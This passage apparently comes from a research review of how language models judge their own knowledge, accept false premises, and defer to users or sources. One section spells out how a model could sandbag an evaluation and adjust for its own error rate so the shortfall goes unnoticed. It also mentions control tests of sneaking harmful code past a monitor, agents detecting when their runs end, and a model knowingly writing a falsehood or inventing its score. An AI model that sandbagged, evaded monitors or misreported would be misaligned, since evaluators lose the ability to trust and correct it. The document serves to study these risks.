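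The gap between predicted and actual success is still large for problems at the edge of what models can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model predicted a 61.7% chance of success on average and solved nine, or 10.3%.

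| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Settling nine open conjectures is a remarkable result, and the ranking was useful (AUROC 0.71). The size of the overconfidence is partly due to the request, which presupposed that 100 such problems existed. A model that accepted this frame had to give each one at least 50%. Choosing problems with high estimates also tends to select those the model has overestimated.

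Agents sometimes underestimate how fast they work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long tasks would take them. The forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long they will take.

The clearest progress is in the confidence agents report after finishing a task, in a test where the frame itself may be wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had agents measure a material's thermal properties by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. For each property, the agents gave a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks, the simulator left out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, and nobody told the agent.

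The current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra gave reliable ranges when the physics was right. When it was wrong, the ranges contained the truth 99% of the time for Claude Fable 5.2 and 94% for Astra, but only 62% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20% to 38% for the open-weight models. A frame with the wrong physics therefore made Opus 5.5, which was otherwise well calibrated, badly overconfident. Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of runs, compared with 66% for Astra and 89% for Fable.

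Asking for wider ranges did not fix the problem. Astra and Fable succeeded by designing experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the faulty simulator was still accurate. This kept 82% of Astra's ranges correct even when Astra did not name the cause. Opus 5.5 scored more than ten times better at its maximum reasoning effort, so it had the ability but did not use it by default.

### Reliability and misuse

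An agent that knows its limits can decline a job, ask for help or warn its user. The same knowledge would help an agent carry out a cyberattack, where one failed step may expose the whole operation. Barkan and colleagues therefore think poor self-knowledge limits some of the risks from current models, but warn that this limit could disappear quickly.

They also discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Suppose a model targets a score of 50 out of 100. It tries its best on 50 questions it is sure about and deliberately fails the rest. If it is right on only 80% of those 50, it scores 40, and evaluators might notice the shortfall.

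Average overconfidence is a weak safeguard, though, because it is easy to correct. A model that knew about its 80% rate could try its best on 62 or 63 questions instead. The Sonnet models made a similar adjustment within nine contracts, without getting better at predicting which tasks they would complete. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because an agent can't use an overall correction to work out which step will fail.

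The protection that poor discrimination gives depends on the consequences of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 24% of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 7% of the rest. That ranking would more than triple the success rate of someone who can try many targets with little consequence for failing. It would be little use to an intruder who gets caught after one mistake, because about three in four of the highest-rated attempts would still fail.

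Awareness of time can likewise be used in two ways. Agents need it to meet users' deadlines, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

Barkan and colleagues suggest measuring the risk more directly by asking models to state their confidence in advance in AI control tests, where a model tries to get harmful code past a monitor. This would show how well a model can pick out the attempts that the monitor would miss.

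## Games that test whether models can read their own knowledge

A model in the contract experiment could have chosen well using only general information about what is hard for language models, and most confidence tests don't rule this out either. Suppose a model gives itself a 30% chance of correctly stating when a minor bishop was born. It may have detected that it has little stored about this bishop, or it may have learned from human writing that minor bishops are obscure. Relying on obscurity fails when the model has learned an obscure fact or hasn't learned a well-known one.

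Privileged access is philosophers' term for the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. A language model would have privileged access if its reports about itself drew on internal information that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

Apparent self-knowledge can have a simpler explanation. One study reported that, after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a follow-up in which the reports tracked the style of the sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and any reader could have made the same guess. According to *Understanding AI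 from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

### The Delegate Game

Animals can't report their confidence, so psychologists let them skip a trial when they are unsure. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted this method for 17 language models from 2024 and 2025. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states.

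Each model first answered every question alone, which showed what it could get right. Ackerman took the questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts), using multiple-choice and short-answer versions of each.

The game then begins with a record of 50 other questions, which shows the model its own unmarked answers and whether a simulated teammate got each question right. For every new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate, without having to state its confidence. Its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. If the teammate was right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

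A model could play well by passing on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore measured partial correlation, the link between two things that remains after removing what a third can explain. With one control, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Let $x$ be whether the model got the question right on its own, $y$ whether it chose to answer in the game, and $z$ how easy the question looks. If $x$ and $y$ correlate at 0.4, but each correlates at 0.6 with $z$, the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ controlling for $z$ is only 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06.

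Ackerman's controls included the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Ackerman also asked the models that supply token probabilities to estimate what share of college-educated people would get each question right. This last control may be too strict. If a model's guess about other people partly reflects what it knows itself, as people's guesses often do, controlling for that guess also removes some real self-knowledge.

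Many models showed a significant link between what they knew and what they chose to answer, and newer models generally did better. But the highest partial correlation on any question set was 0.3, and few models showed the link on all four sets. A second measure replaced correctness with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options. With this measure, which doesn't penalise a model for being confidently wrong, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5.

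Some models had usable self-knowledge but applied it badly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report by Ackerman, reports a significant link on all four sets for Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Yet Grok 3 passed far too often. It sometimes wrote out its own answer but still handed the question to a teammate who had got 5 of 50 right. GPT-5 was too reluctant to pass, more so than any other model.

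Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than its general ability would suggest. When the prompt left room for explanations, it sometimes invented its score on the first 50 questions, giving 22% in one reply and 64% in another. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones.

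Surface cues often predicted whether a model passed at least as well as its own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them.

The game may not require self-assessment. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between the letter for passing and the letters for the answers, so a strong preference for "B" could make it less likely to pass even if it isn't assessing what it knows. Ackerman ran another version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, then saw the question again. The effect was smaller but mostly remained.

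When models were asked directly for their confidence, their ratings followed surface cues more closely than their game decisions did, and in most cases followed the model's own entropy less closely. Stated confidence may therefore understate what a model can detect about its own knowledge.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. This is a separate ability from knowing that it knows the answer, just as people sometimes know that they know a word but can't bring it to mind. Ackerman shows the model a question from the first test again, without its earlier answer. He tells the model that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model must work out what it would normally answer and then avoid it.

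Models also change answers because of small changes in wording, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission". The score compares the two rates of change:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.375, where 1 is perfect self-prediction. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Choosing randomly among four options would change the answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answers much less often than that.

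The low scores don't rule out some self-prediction, but models could also change their answers more often for other reasons. The models with raised change rates did better than chance on questions they had first got wrong, which they would not have done by choosing at random. When GPT-4o changed its answer, it picked its original second choice 43.5% of the time on science questions and 73.1% on factual ones, compared with 33% by chance. A model that picked options it found implausible would rarely pick its second choice. A model might also make its choice noisier, which would raise the entropy of that choice.

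The table gives the results for models with usable token probabilities, which excludes GPT-5 and most of the Claude models.

| Model | Science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Passed every check | Passed every check |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, thinking off | Passed every check | No significant increase |
| Grok 3, Qwen3 235B | Could be noise | Could be noise |
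| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Could be noise | Could be noise |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No significant increase | Could be noise |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, thinking on | Could be implausible picks | Could be implausible picks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No significant increase | Could be implausible picks |
| Claude Haiku 3 | No significant increase | No significant increase |

Only the three OpenAI models passed every check on both sets, and one of them is small. Ackerman takes this as a sign that post-training matters as well as size. The models also rank differently in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether they can answer a question and knowing what they would answer seem to be separate skills.

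### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outsider's, which neither of the previous games does. A typical question gives the model a prompt and asks what the second character of its response would be. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions and tested it on types of task that it hadn't seen in training. They then trained a second model, the outsider, on the same facts about the first.

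Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. For GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

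The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without training it on any new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then extract the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

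Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for the same advantage in 21 open models without any fine-tuning. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

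The prompted measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from asking the model questions such as which sentence is better English. If a model can read its own state, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

Any model resembles itself more than it resembles others, so a simple comparison would favour self-prediction even without privileged access. To control for this, Song and colleagues included near-twins, models with the same design and training that started from different random numbers. They found that being the same model added nothing beyond similarity, either for grammar or in a second experiment on choosing the next word. The models did well on grammar with both measures, but the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

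The results are compatible. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides which one is predicting itself, and Binder and colleagues didn't compare near-twins. A twin of Llama, trained on the same facts, might have predicted Llama's behaviour almost as well as Llama did. The changed-behaviour experiment doesn't settle this, because a twin with the same extra fine-tuning would probably have changed in much the same way.

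The study by Song and colleagues has a weakness too. A question about which sentence is better English isn't about the model's own probabilities, so a model might have access to them but no reason to use it. The study also didn't test whether training could teach a model to use such access.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, accepts both findings. In its interpretation, models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but neither study shows that they are aware of how they process information. A model can find out what it would do by running its own computations, and a closely related model can predict this the same way because its computations are nearly the same.

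Fine-tuning doesn't always give a model an advantage in judging claims about itself, though. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their answers would change if a prompt were different. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did after the same training. Both models are much smaller than GPT-4o, and the questions were harder to answer by simulating a word or two.

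### Features for known and unknown names

Behaviour alone does not reveal the mechanism, but researchers can also look inside a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

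Some features responded almost exclusively to one group or the other, across all four types of name. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These features were most distinct around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model.

The features also affect behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Blocking the model from writing to the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in larger models.

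The researchers found these features using the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the post-trained model. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, so the model is less likely to have simply memorised a list of topics to refuse.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to decline to answer, and features for known names suppress that refusal. According to a review of the paper, a name like that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact in question, so the model makes one up.

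This internal signal reflects familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of the requested fact. Recognising a city helps predict whether a model knows the city's country, but is a poor guide to whether it knows the city's third mayor. People rely on similar cues. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that the feeling of knowing something is based on whatever comes to mind, such as a sense of familiarity, rather than on direct inspection of memory.

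Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested what happens to a model's judgement of its own knowledge when that knowledge changes. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and took the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its judgement. Then they fine-tuned it on new facts. In a separate run, they trained it on the facts first and then on the yes-or-no judgement.

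| Model | Accuracy before → after new facts (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgement training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 → 22 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35 → 41 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39 → 51 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 → 60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66 → 72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 → 72 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
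| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 → 76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Every model learned new facts, but six of the seven became worse at judging which questions they could answer. If a model read its knowledge directly, its judgements should have reflected the change. Judgement training fixed the problem, though it may have worked partly by teaching the models which kinds of question they usually get right.

This seems to conflict with Binder and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour, though a difference between the tasks may explain why. A model that simulates its answer will automatically pick up any change in that answer, but the simulation doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

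Fu and colleagues also traced where the judgement forms. In the Qwen models, it was strongest about two thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier research on other models placed factual recall about one third of the way through. Ferrando and colleagues' name features appear near that earlier point. A model may therefore recognise a name first and turn that recognition into a judgement later, and an error could occur between the two steps. Even if the judgement is correct, the model may not abstain. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has separate representations of whether a question has an answer and of its own tendency to decline.

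### Is self-monitoring introspection?

All this evidence concerns whether a model has access to information about itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such access is necessary for introspection but not enough.

Singh and colleagues first show that a test can easily fail to establish that a model has access to its own activations. In one earlier experiment, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better, so its success didn't establish that it was reading its activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

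In another experiment, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes detected the change. Nothing in the text revealed it, so this shows that Claude had access to its internal state. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on four open-weight models and added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too. They seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not what caused it.

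The philosophical objection applies even to a model that never makes this mistake. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. Likewise, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever their size passed some threshold would detect tampering reliably without representing the activations as its own. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection also requires a second-order representation, which is a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Binder and colleagues' self-simulation would give a model access to its internal states without a second-order representation.

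Some philosophers set a weaker standard for introspection, holding that people answer "do I believe that it is raining?" by considering whether it is raining, without inspecting their own minds. Singh and colleagues grant that models could more easily meet this standard. Binder and colleagues define introspection differently, as any access to facts about oneself that don't follow from the training data. Much of the disagreement over whether models "introspect" is therefore about what the word means.

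A self-model doesn't require introspection, so a signal that responds to familiar names can be part of one. The distinction between such a signal and introspection still matters for calibration, because the signal can't correct for its own weakness. If a model could represent that its confidence rested only on a familiar name, it could discount that confidence when the question asked for an obscure detail. None of these experiments shows a model doing that.

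### A self-image inherited from human text

If models don't read their abilities directly, their assumptions about themselves must have another source. In a forum comment, *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, the researcher Jacob Pfau suggests that this source is human writing. Nearly everyone who wrote the training text could remember yesterday, see well and use tools reliably. A model trained to continue that text would learn to act as if it had the same abilities. This could explain why a model insists that it is right about an image it has plainly misread.

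Pfau compares such models to colour-blind people, who may not find out for years, until they take a test with coloured dots. For a model, the equivalent of that test would be training and testing aimed at one particular ability. Pfau therefore expects models to come to understand their limits separately in each area, not all at once. In Pfau's view, Gemini 3 had mostly overcome the problem for vision but not for memory across conversations.

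Ackerman's results offer an indirect test. Models often passed on questions that looked hard for people, even when the models were good at them, as they would if they had borrowed their idea of difficulty from people. But the questions were about facts and science, not memory, sight or tools. The models could also have learned what is hard for people without mistaking themselves for people.

A better test would look at abilities where models outperform people. If models' self-estimates are based on human abilities, they should be too low there, whereas a general tendency to sound confident would make them too high everywhere. The agents that overestimated how long their tasks would take fit the first prediction, since most written accounts of how long work takes are about human workers. But that is only one ability, and the agents could have had too little experience of timing their own work.

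An inherited self-image would also be part of a model's frame, because it would help determine what the model treats as possible. A model that assumes it sees an image clearly has no reason to check whether it misread the image, however carefully it estimates the chance that its reasoning about the image is wrong.

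## Questions with a false assumption or a changed detail

A few words can give a question a false frame. For example, "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" presupposes that London is the French capital. Questions like this are a good test of frame-blindness because researchers can check separately whether the model knows the assumption is false.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, put such questions to Minerva-7B, a small model from Sapienza University of Rome trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They took 25 well-known facts, wrote a matching falsehood for each, and presented every falsehood in five ways, all in Italian.

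| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Wrong answers (of 25) | Wrong answers with the true name readable inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposed by the question | 18 | 18 |
| Attributed to general agreement | 4 | 2 |
| Attributed to an invented source | 3 | 1 |
| Stated as a premise | 3 | 3 |
| Leading question | 1 | 1 |

Ignorance can't explain this pattern. In each of the other four versions, the model got at least 21 of the 25 facts right. It got 16 facts wrong when the question presupposed the falsehood but right when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise. The reverse happened with only one fact. The model also answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly.

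Davide and Collovà looked for the missing knowledge inside the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the network into words the model could produce. In all 18 cases, the true name was among the ten highest-ranked words somewhere in the later layers. This is weak evidence by itself that the model had registered a contradiction, because the words "capital of France" would probably activate "Paris" either way.

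An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers took the 25 wrong answers in which the true name was readable and had the model answer again while they erased the direction for the false name from its activations. Two people who didn't know which answers came from which condition judged that 11 were now correct. Erasing a random direction corrected none. (The intervention also made three answers worse.)

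The model may even represent internally that the premise is false. A simple classifier trained on its activations could tell true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, on facts that weren't in the classifier's training data. Davide and Collovà erased this signal too, which corrected no answers, and they concluded that it doesn't control what the model says. But erasing a signal that a premise is false is unlikely to correct an answer, so strengthening the signal would be a better test.

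The comparison is flawed because the five versions differ in more than how they present the falsehood, contrary to the paper's description. Most of the presupposing questions don't ask for the disputed fact, as the other versions do. For example, a question about population gives the model no reason to name the French capital. A fairer comparison would use a question that states openly that London is the capital of France and then asks for its population.

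The scoring is also rough, because it searches each reply for the right name and can't recognise a paraphrase or a denial. A reply that objected without naming Paris might count as wrong. One of the falsehoods isn't clearly false, either. The study treats "How many litres of blood does the liver filter each day?" as a mistake for the kidneys, but the liver filters blood too. This item accounts for 4 of the 29 errors. At least three of those came from the versions that didn't presuppose the falsehood, so dropping the item would make the contrast sharper.

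The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, but it does show that the model had the facts and mostly failed to use them unless asked for them. An ordinary test could also miss this failure. If the model gives the correct population of London with 95% confidence, a grader who checks only the population figure will mark it right, and the model's calibration will look fine.

### Why listeners accept what a question assumes

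A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted. Negating the sentence or turning it into a question usually leaves the presupposition unchanged. "Ana's brother is a dentist", "Ana's brother isn't a dentist" and "Is Ana's brother a dentist?" all presuppose that Ana has a brother.

Someone who had never heard of Ana's brother would normally just add him to what they know about her. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in 1979. He compared a conversation to a game in which the score adjusts so that whatever a player does counts as a legal move. Accommodation saves a lot of time because people don't have to establish that the brother exists before mentioning his job. It goes wrong when the listener has good reason to think the presupposition is false but accepts it anyway.

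Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether models go along with claims that they can identify as false. The researchers took German parties' positions from an official voting-advice tool and asked about each one directly, in a true and a false version ("Is it true that the party is in favour of this?"). They then asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the party was in favour of something it opposed. The models answered each question three times.

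When asked loaded questions, GPT-4o accepted the false claim in 41.4% of its replies, rejected it in 38.1%, and was unclear in the rest. Mistral 7B accepted it in 64.1% and rejected it in 10.4%. Nearly half of Llama 3 8B's replies were unclear.

GPT-4o rejected false claims more often when it knew the relevant facts, but not reliably. When it had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false claim in all three replies for only 53% of the loaded questions. It accepted the false claim in all three replies 85% of the time when it had answered at most one of the six correctly. Like most of the Minerva questions, these loaded questions ask about something other than the false claim, in this case the voters.

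A model could learn to accommodate from human text, because people accommodate all the time and tend to avoid contradicting each other. Lachenmaier and colleagues see signs of this politeness in the direct questions. GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". For Mistral the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. (Llama showed almost no difference, though it was close to guessing.)

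Imitation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a comparison in which model-written dialogue was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to include attempts to establish shared understanding, such as clarifying questions. Models that simply copied people would make such attempts about as often as people do.

Training for helpfulness could explain the difference. A reply that gives the requested number looks more helpful than one that questions the request, especially to a rater who hasn't noticed the false premise. Davide and Collovà suggest a similar explanation for Minerva, whose preference training used a single reward model built mainly on English data. They didn't test the base model. If it accommodated false premises just as often, post-training couldn't be the original cause.

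### Agreement with users and deference to sources

Accommodation is easy to confuse with sycophancy, since in both cases the model goes along with something false that the user seems to believe. But a sycophantic model is responding to an opinion the user has stated, such as "I'm certain the answer is A", and has to take a position on it, whereas accommodation involves a presupposition, which the user takes for granted and doesn't raise for discussion.

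Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy by adding opposite opinions to the same prompt. They used three sets of questions without an agreed right answer: whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, which of two replies was better, and yes-or-no debate topics. The score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user leans yes})+\tau}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user leans no})+\tau}$$

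where "yes" stands for whichever answer the researchers chose as the reference, and $\tau$ is one millionth, to avoid dividing by zero. If a model says "yes" to 60% of questions when the user leans that way and to 30% when the user leans the other way, it scores about 0.30. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores zero.

Nearly all of the six models' average scores were positive, and they generally rose as the user sounded more certain. On the Reddit posts, the averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. This means that Sonnet was roughly 1.3 times as likely to give an answer when the user favoured it, and Mistral roughly 3.3 times as likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user on the debate topics.

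Mistral's average of 1.35 on choosing between replies is harder to interpret. One of the wordings in that average scored 5.97, close to the formula's maximum of 6. A score that high means the model essentially never chose the reference answer when the user leaned against it, so the size of the score depends mostly on the choice of $\tau$.

Bhalla and Gligorić call the added opinions "presuppositions", but most of them are stated openly, as in "It is certainly the case." The Minerva results suggest that the distinction matters, because openly stated falsehoods misled that model far less often than presupposed ones. If its main problem were deference to the user, the stated falsehoods should have misled it at least as often. Models in Tsui's tests also usually corrected trivial errors that the user's message openly stated, which fits this pattern.

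Telling a model not to be sycophantic worked poorly, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. A longer prompt worked much better. It told the model to identify what the user was suggesting, work out its answer under the opposite suggestion, and then answer from general knowledge. For the most confident opinions about debate topics, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, but it made Haiku disagree even more. The first step is easy when the user has just stated an opinion, but it becomes the hard part when the question contains a hidden presupposition.

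Deference to a source seems to be another separate tendency. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

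The researchers then located a direction in the models' activations for each kind of cue and removed one direction at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. Two other model families showed the same pattern, so training a model not to defer to users may leave its deference to sources largely intact.

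This makes it plausible that accommodation has its own mechanism, but nobody has run the same experiment with presuppositions. The two studies also had different results for sources, since an invented source misled Minerva on only 3 of 25 facts. This may be because the facts in Minerva's test were very easy and the prompts invited a correction.

### An on-device model and frontier models

Some deployed models accept false premises most of the time. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested an Apple model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device and is available to app developers. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 ordinary questions as controls.

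The model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions and declined or challenged the other 30.9%. It declined only one of the control questions (0.7%), so when it did object, it had usually detected a real problem. As a signal of a false premise, its objections have an AUROC of about 0.65, which is better than chance, but they miss most cases.

| Model | Confident made-up answers to false-premise questions (%) |
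|---|---|
| Apple on-device model | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7 |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3 |

The other three models are about as small, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Part of it may come from the definition of a confident answer, which requires the model to state at least 80% confidence. On factual questions, the Apple model stated almost 99% confidence on average, so nearly all its invented answers would count. An invented answer given 70% confidence wouldn't count. The models also ran on different software, and the Apple model had to fit its replies into a fixed structure, which might leave less room for an objection.

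The audit doesn't establish whether the model knew that the premises were false. Some of the model's errors may come from ordinary ignorance, as on AA-Omniscience. Pandey and colleagues cut confident made-up answers from 75% to 3% by sampling several answers to each question and having the system abstain when they disagreed. This is one sign of ignorance, because invented details tend to vary from one sample to the next. The method would probably miss an error on the London question, because a model that accepts the premise can give the same population every time.

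Frontier models do better but still fail to reject many false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures can't be compared with those in Anthropic's earlier cards, because Anthropic had made the test harder, or with those from the on-device audit, because the questions differ. A rejection rate also needs a control like the audit's 150 ordinary questions, since a model that challenged every question would score 100%.

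The honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no false-premise test, but it includes MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For example, it was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt steered it to do so. In its reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but judged the response to be low in harm.

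That isn't frame-blindness, because the model recognised the problem, as GPT-5.5 did in Chen and colleagues' impossible tasks. A strong model's false answer to a loaded question may therefore be a poor sign of what it noticed, so evaluators would also need to read its reasoning.

### Familiar questions with a changed detail

A model can also introduce a false assumption itself by treating a changed question as one it has seen before. In a classic puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them with him. If the boat can instead carry all three, one trip is enough. A model that gives the solution to the original puzzle will still have the farmer going back and forth.

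In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. On 68 questions, accuracy fell for all six models tested, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

This resembles the fault-tree experiments, with "none of the other answers" in place of "all other problems". In both cases, the list determined which possibilities were seriously considered, even though it included an option covering everything else.

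Exact memory of the original answers should have helped on these questions, though the drop is often taken as a sign of memorisation. A student who remembers that the answer is a particular drug, and sees that it isn't on the list, will choose "none of the other answers". The result fits better with a model that picks whichever listed option best matches the question. The model might also have learned from ordinary exams that "none" is rarely right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a small drop, as one would expect if it worked out the answer before comparing it with the options.

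*MixRea* (2026) tests for a different failure, inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task miss something in plain view. Its 2,246 multiple-choice questions cover nine types of reasoning and mix explicit information with implicit cues. A question of this general kind might ask for the quickest way to a restaurant and mention in passing that it is Monday, when the restaurant is closed. Someone who attends only to the explicit task will compare the routes and miss that the restaurant is closed.

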